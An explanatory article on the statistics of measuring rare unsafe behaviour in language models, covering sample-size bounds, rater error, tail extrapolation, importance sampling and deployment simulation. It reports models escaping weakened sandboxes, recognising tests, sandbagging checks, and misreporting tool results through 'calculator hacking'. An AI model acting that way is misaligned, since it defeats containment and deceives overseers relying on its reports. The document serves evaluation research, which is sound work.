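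Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but weak evidence that the search would catch others, because a method that catches only half of such incidents would find all four 6% of the time. Sampling unflagged transcripts also could not have revealed the earlier failure, because the relevant runs were never in the collection that Anthropic searched. Four in 481 million is not an estimate of how often Claude does this when it has the chance, because Anthropic deliberately searched a wide range of transcripts, many of them from tests unrelated to cybersecurity.

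Anthropic also reports results of this sort from ordinary monitoring. Its report on Claude Mythos 5.1 describes behaviour seen in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and no cases of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task) or overtly malicious actions. To turn "no cases" into an upper bound on how often such behaviour occurs, a reader needs to know how many outputs the monitor covered and what share of real cases it would have caught.

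### When the people checking disagree

The screening arithmetic assumed that people judge flagged outputs correctly, but OpenAI's October 2025 work on sensitive conversations suggests that even experts often disagree about them. The Decoder reports that outside experts reviewed over 1,800 outputs, and The Star (2025) reports that they agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

Independent raters who are each right 85% of the time would agree about this often. If such raters checked the 1,009 flagged outputs in the earlier example, a single rater would confirm about 8 of the 9 unsafe outputs but would also wrongly confirm about 150 harmless ones. Requiring three raters to confirm each flag would reduce the harmless ones to about 3, but would miss 3 or 4 of the unsafe ones. Most harmless outputs are probably easier to judge than the ones OpenAI's experts saw, so these figures are pessimistic. But an evaluator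 should measure how often raters wrongly confirm a flag before treating their verdicts as the truth.

Mistakes like these also make improvements look smaller. The experts found 39% to 52% fewer problematic outputs from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Suppose the true share of problematic outputs had fallen by half, from 40% to 20%. Raters who are right 85% of the time would report a fall from 43% to 29%, or only about a third.

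Agreement figures from ordinary traffic can make raters look more reliable than they are. Two raters who each flag one output in 1,000 at random will agree on 99.8% of outputs, because both mark nearly everything as safe. A report on a rare behaviour should therefore give the agreement rate among outputs that at least one rater flagged. For these two raters, that rate would be only about one in 2,000.

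Raters and software may also need to check more than one output at a time. OpenAI writes in a later post that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across several messages or buried in an ordinary conversation. Software that checks each output separately may miss such a case, and so may a person who checks a random sample the same way.

### Comparing two small rates

Small rates are even harder to compare than to estimate. In November 2026, Anthropic published results for several Claude models working as agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports the share of the test's more than 1,800 scenarios in which each model used material from outside the sandbox. The counts and intervals below assume exactly 1,800 independent scenarios.

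| Model | Used outside material | Approximate scenarios | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 56 | 2.4% to 4.0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 59 | 2.6% to 4.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 92 | 4.2% to 6.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 702 | 36.8% to 41.3% |

Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by only three or four scenarios. The standard error of the difference is 0.6 percentage points, three times the difference itself. To tell rates p₁ and p₂ apart with 80% power, each model needs about

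n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent scenarios. For 3.1% and 3.3%, that is about 120,000 per model, or 67 times as many as the test had. About 20 would be enough to tell Mythos 5.2 from Mythos 5. So the title of Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) is right if the comparison is with Mythos 5, but these figures don't support the same claim about Opus 5.5.

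Giving both models the same scenarios can reduce the number needed. If the models behaved differently on only 2% of scenarios, about 39,000 scenarios would be enough. Changes in rarer behaviour are still hard to measure, since detecting that a developer has halved a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 470,000 independent outputs from each version.

The definition of the behaviour can matter far more than these small differences. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a separate Anthropic test, Siren, which gives agents routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Faisal reports that the newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. In 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, they used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed.

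O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tried three safeguards together: telling the model about the sandbox and its rules, checking its actions before they run, and giving it a way to report weaknesses. Misuse then fell to zero for five of the six models tested. Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios, so if each model ran all of them once, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the misuse rate of those five at about 0.18%. But the scenarios are variations on 26 sandbox environments. If a model always behaved the same way within an environment, the test would amount to 26 independent trials, and the bound would be 11%. The right bound is probably between the two, but we can't tell where from a count of zero.

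## Estimating rates too low to observe directly

The rule of three implies that an evaluator needs about three million outputs, all of them safe, to be 95% sure that a model gives an unsafe output less than once in a million. Some researchers estimate rates this low with fewer outputs by extrapolating a trend from the riskiest prompts in a small test to the far larger number of prompts that users will send. Others sample from a distribution in which the behaviour is common, then correct for the difference. OpenAI still counts directly but has automated the process, replaying hundreds of thousands of real conversations through a model before releasing it.

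### Extending a line from the riskiest prompts

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts, and users will send 100,000 of the same kind. The riskiest of the 100,000 will probably be riskier than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast how much riskier it will be.

They first measure the per-prompt rate p for each test prompt and convert it to a score:

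ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A higher rate gives a higher score. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts whose score exceeds ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random numbers follows one of three distributions. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail of this form. It isn't guaranteed to be the right distribution for language models, so the assumption has to be judged by how accurate its forecasts are.

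Call ψₙ the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Then S(ψₙ) is 1/n, whose logarithm is −ln n, so

−ln n = aψₙ + b, which gives ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

The published version of the last step has a minus sign before b, apparently by mistake. The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, put in a larger n, and convert the resulting score back into a rate.

If each rate is written as 1 in 10^z, the formula implies that z shrinks by the same fraction every time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the top 1% of prompts reach a rate of one in a million (z = 6) and the top 0.1% reach one in 10,000 (z = 4), then each further tenfold increase multiplies z by two thirds.

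| Share of prompts that reach the rate | z | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60, or 1.7% |

An evaluator who drew one output for each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly see nothing wrong. Yet the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries. The forecast is also sensitive to single measurements. If the top 0.1% had reached only one in 100,000, a tenth of the measured rate, the forecast would have been about 1 in 3,000, roughly a fiftieth of the original. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it more stable, but all ten come from the same small test.

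### How good the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, averaged 2.4, or a factor of about 250.

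The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A developer with one test and one forecast can't tell which group the forecast belongs to.

Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high. They made up 34% of the total, against 72% for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues treat 50% as unbiased, but even perfect forecasts would be too low 63% of the time, because the method forecasts the rate that one prompt in n exceeds, and the worst of n random prompts has a 63% chance of exceeding that rate. The 34% therefore suggests that the method tends to overestimate.

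They also forecast the chance that at least one output shows the behaviour when each prompt gets one output. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is especially risky. With 100,000 prompts that each have a rate of 1 in 50,000, it is 86%. The average error of these forecasts was 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20.

Nearly all these results concern a stand-in for the behaviour. A few hundred outputs are too few to measure a rate of one in a million, so the researchers chose one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, or a keyword within it, and calculated its probability directly from the model's token probabilities. This calculation misses the many other wordings in which a model can give the same information.

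A smaller experiment was closer to the real question. The researchers drew 100 or 500 outputs per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the highest rate in the test would remain the highest gave an average error of 0.47. But 500 outputs provide little information about rates far below 1 in 500, so this success was with behaviour that ordinary resampling could already detect.

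People still have to check the keyword matches, because an output may name an ingredient to warn against it, and software that looks only for the word will count the warning as a failure. The line depends on only ten prompts. With 100 outputs for each, one person could read all 1,000 in about 17 hours, starting with the ones that contain the keyword.

Reading won't help if the test lacks the prompts that trigger the behavior. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 uses an unusual phrasing that always makes the model comply. A test of 1,000 prompts has only a 2% chance of including one, and if it doesn't, the ten highest scores won't reflect it. Jones and colleagues also drew their test prompts and later prompts from the same source, whereas people who want harmful information will change their prompts when the first ones fail.

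### Making the behaviour common and correcting for it

Extrapolation needs per-prompt rates, and Angell and colleagues offer a way to measure low ones with less compute, called *importance sampling*. They draw outputs from a second distribution in which the behaviour is common, then weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second distribution.

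The correction is exact. Recall that the per-prompt rate is p(x) = Σ π(y | x) · u(x, y), where π is the policy and u is 1 for an unsafe output and 0 otherwise. Let g(y | x) be the probability of output y under the second distribution. Multiplying and dividing each term by g changes nothing:

p(x) = Σ g(y | x) · [π(y | x) / g(y | x)] · u(x, y).

The right-hand side is the average, over outputs drawn from g, of the weight π/g multiplied by the label. An evaluator can therefore estimate it by drawing k outputs from g, adding up the weights of the unsafe ones, and dividing by k. For this to work, g only has to give some probability to every unsafe output the original model could produce.

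Suppose 100 of 500 draws show the behaviour, and those 100 have an average weight of 0.0005, meaning that the original model was typically about 2,000 times less likely to write them. The estimated rate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the evaluator had drawn 500 outputs from the original model instead, the chance of seeing no unsafe output would have been 95%.

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 directly sampled outputs per prompt, and found that their method gave similar answers with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. This held for harmful requests, flattery and invented facts. They left out every prompt whose 10,000 direct outputs included no harmful ones, since there was nothing to compare. The check therefore provides little evidence about the method's accuracy at the lowest rates, where it would be most useful. One of their estimates, for the model Phi-4,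 is five in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by ordinary sampling.

Because the estimates took little compute, the researchers could test how much wording matters. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For Phi-4, the estimated rate of harmful outputs was about one in a million for "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" and 19% for "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" The second wording had the highest estimate of the 25, so some of the gap may come from picking the highest of many uncertain estimates. Still, ordinary sampling confirmed that the wordings with the highest estimates produced harmful outputs sooner. A very low rate for one prompt is therefore poor evidence of how the model will respond when someone words the same request differently.

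### Failures that the second distribution rarely produces

Importance sampling is *unbiased*, meaning that its estimates would average out to the true rate over many repetitions, but an evaluator usually runs it only once. Suppose a model has two kinds of failure, each occurring once in 10,000 outputs, and the second distribution produces the first kind often but the second kind only once in 100,000 draws. In 199 of every 200 studies of 500 draws, the evaluator sees only the first kind and reports about half the true rate. In the remaining study, a failure of the second kind appears with a weight of 10, and the estimate rises to about 2%, a hundred times too high. The average over all 200 studies is correct, but no single estimate is close to the true rate.

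In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) set up importance sampling to find the most toxic stories that a small model writes. It estimated their rate well, at 4.5 per 100,000 against a true figure of about 4.4. When they widened the definition to include milder toxicity and reused the same outputs, the estimate was only 12 per 100,000, while the true rate was about 29. The distribution they sampled from had concentrated on the worst stories and produced too few of the milder ones.

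Mistaken labels can also cause equally large errors in the other direction, making the estimate too high. An ordinary refusal is roughly as likely under the original model as under the second distribution, or more likely, so its weight may be 1 or more. If a grader wrongly marks one such refusal as unsafe among 500 draws, the estimate rises by at least 0.2 percentage points, which is 20 times the rate in the worked case. A person should therefore read the outputs labelled unsafe, from the highest weight down. There are only 100 of them in the worked case. Reading them won't reveal a kind of failure that never appeared, so someone also has to ask which kinds the second distribution might leave out.

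### Copying the promising outputs

Liu and colleagues propose an alternative, *weighted ensemble sampling*, which draws every token from the original model. The software writes many outputs at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to lead to the behaviour. It copies outputs in the sparse, promising groups and drops some from the crowded ones. Each copy then continues with its own random draws. The software adjusts the outputs' weights so that each group's total stays the same, which keeps the estimate unbiased however the groups are formed.

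Suppose there are 100 unfinished outputs, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them are starting to look unsafe. The software might keep 50 of the 98 harmless-looking outputs, with a combined weight of 0.98, and replace the other two with 50 copies in total, with a combined weight of 0.02. Each copy then has a weight of 0.0004. If five copies end up unsafe and no other outputs do, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. At that rate, 100 ordinary samples would include no unsafe outputs about 82% of the time.

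The gains so far are modest. For toxic stories, which had a rate of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best ways of grouping needed about half as many outputs as direct sampling for the same precision. Grouping by toxicity score alone needed 2.6 times as many as direct sampling, because the first few words of a story rarely show how it will turn out. Even with the best grouping, estimates from runs of 14,336 outputs had a standard deviation of 2 in 100,000, more than the rate itself.

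The same experiment is a reason to be cautious about importance sampling. Judging by the spread of its estimates, importance sampling needed about 1.6 times as many outputs as direct sampling for that prompt, whereas Angell and colleagues found a saving. The experiment used a tiny story-writing model, and the people who ran it were promoting a rival method, but the saving clearly depends on how well the second distribution suits the case.

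Weighted ensembles still depend on a person's or grader's idea of what counts as unsafe. Their practical advantage is that an evaluator who later changes that idea can relabel the same outputs and get an unbiased estimate. In the toxicity example, the relabelled estimates ranged from 28.5 to 33 per 100,000, close to the true rate of 29.

### Replaying real conversations

Both kinds of sampling estimate rates on chosen prompts. A company about to release a model also wants to know how it will behave on the prompts its users send. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have the new model write the next output in real conversations, use the results to forecast how often it will misbehave, and check those forecasts against real traffic after release. They track 20 kinds of misbehaviour and use 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

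One new output is sampled for each conversation. Because the goal is to estimate an average over conversations, adding a new prompt improves the estimate more than resampling an old one, and a company with millions of logged conversations can easily add prompts. The design also matches real use, where most messages receive a single output.

Realistic prompts also make tests harder for models to recognise. This matters because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation came from a test, it classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and about 99% or more of those from conventional tests as tests.

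OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 13 cases, across three releases, in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content, such as hateful or sexual material, rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test, made of prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted it in 7. Across all the tracked behaviours, including deception, the simulation predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes. Its median error for the rates themselves was a factor of 1.5.

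For GPT-5.4, however, Williams and colleagues found that a much simpler forecast did about as well as the simulation. The simpler forecast was that every rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate on 11 of 20 behaviours but no better on average (one-sided p = 0.66).

The researchers point out that many of the rates were similar for the two models, which makes it hard to improve on a forecast of "no change", and that the simulation was more accurate than that forecast on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. But nobody knows before release which behaviours will change that much. A developer has only the forecasts, and would naturally worry about the ones that differ most from the last observed rate. Five forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from that rate by a factor of two or more.

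| Behaviour (per 100,000 outputs) | GPT-5.2 observed | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Three of the five rates moved in the forecast direction. The forecasts for the other two would have been falsely reassuring, because the simulation predicted a large fall and the rate rose. One of these was *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast of 1.7 was about 21 times too low, while using the old rate of 11.0 as the prediction would have been only about three times too low.

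To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and prompts now matched the original conversations, any remaining error had to come from the simulation. Imperfect simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Tools are especially hard to reproduce because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation.

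A separate study of 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff used another model to imitate the tools, giving it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and records of past tool results. When an automated judge had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those aids for the imitating model, the figure was 11.6%.

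Even better simulation won't measure behaviour too rare to appear in the sample, because the method still estimates rates by counting occurrences. OpenAI doesn't expect to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

People have to decide which behaviours to track and whether an odd pattern in the outputs is a new kind of misbehaviour. They should also read the outputs that the graders flag. At a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 conversations, calculator hacking would produce about 250 flagged outputs in 700,000 conversations, which one person could read in about four hours.

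### Doing the same with public conversations

Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use. They drew one new output from each of five OpenAI models for about 100,000 conversations and compared the rates of 19 behaviours with those in real traffic.

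Ninety-five percent of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the observed rate. This is imprecise, but the rates ranged over a factor of about 10,000, so an outsider could tell common problems from rare ones. In the main study's direct comparison, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations.

Errors with WildChat were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours connected with tools and long tasks than for the rest. People seldom asked chatbots for that kind of work in 2023. Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The exception was concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. A grader, human or automated, can hardly tell that a model is hiding doubts when it sees only a confident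 answer.

### Which method for which question

| | Access needed | What it estimates | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extrapolation | Typical prompts, and token probabilities or many outputs per prompt | The highest per-prompt rate among many more prompts | The test lacks the riskiest kind of prompt, or the keyword is a poor stand-in |
| Importance sampling and weighted ensembles | The model's weights or internal workings | The per-prompt rate for a chosen prompt | Importance sampling misses some failures or relies on a few heavy outputs; weighted ensembles can be very noisy |
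| Deployment simulation | Recent real conversations and the new model | The average rate in ordinary use | Tools behave differently, users change, or the event is too rare to appear |

The methods can be combined. Angell and colleagues used per-prompt rates from importance sampling to predict the highest rates among prompts they had set aside. The predictions were good, but the test was easy because rewordings of the same requests appeared in both sets of prompts. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying a sample that overrepresents risky conversations and then correcting for the excess, which might catch events that a plain sample would miss.

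*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates a small probability in stages, using only a model's prompts and outputs. If 10% of prompts lead to long outputs, 10% of those to very long ones, and 10% of those to extremely long ones, the probability of an extremely long output is 1 in 1,000. The method can work with as few as 200 outputs, but it draws prompts from an artificial distribution that the researchers built from another model's vocabulary. They warn against reading the results as rates in real use. The results are better suited to comparing models under identical conditions.

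The choice of method also depends on whether an overestimate or an underestimate would be worse. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared ways of estimating how often a random prompt makes a small model pick a particular token, at rates from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. Their own method often scored best when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates equally. A method that tended to overestimate could score better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they might be for a catastrophic failure.

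Some older methods in that comparison often returned exactly zero because their search never found the event. Such a zero is weaker evidence than a clean safety test. Finding no unsafe outputs in 500 direct draws puts an upper bound of 0.6% on the per-prompt rate, but the same result from another distribution gives no bound unless the evaluator knows how large the importance weights of the unsampled outputs could be.
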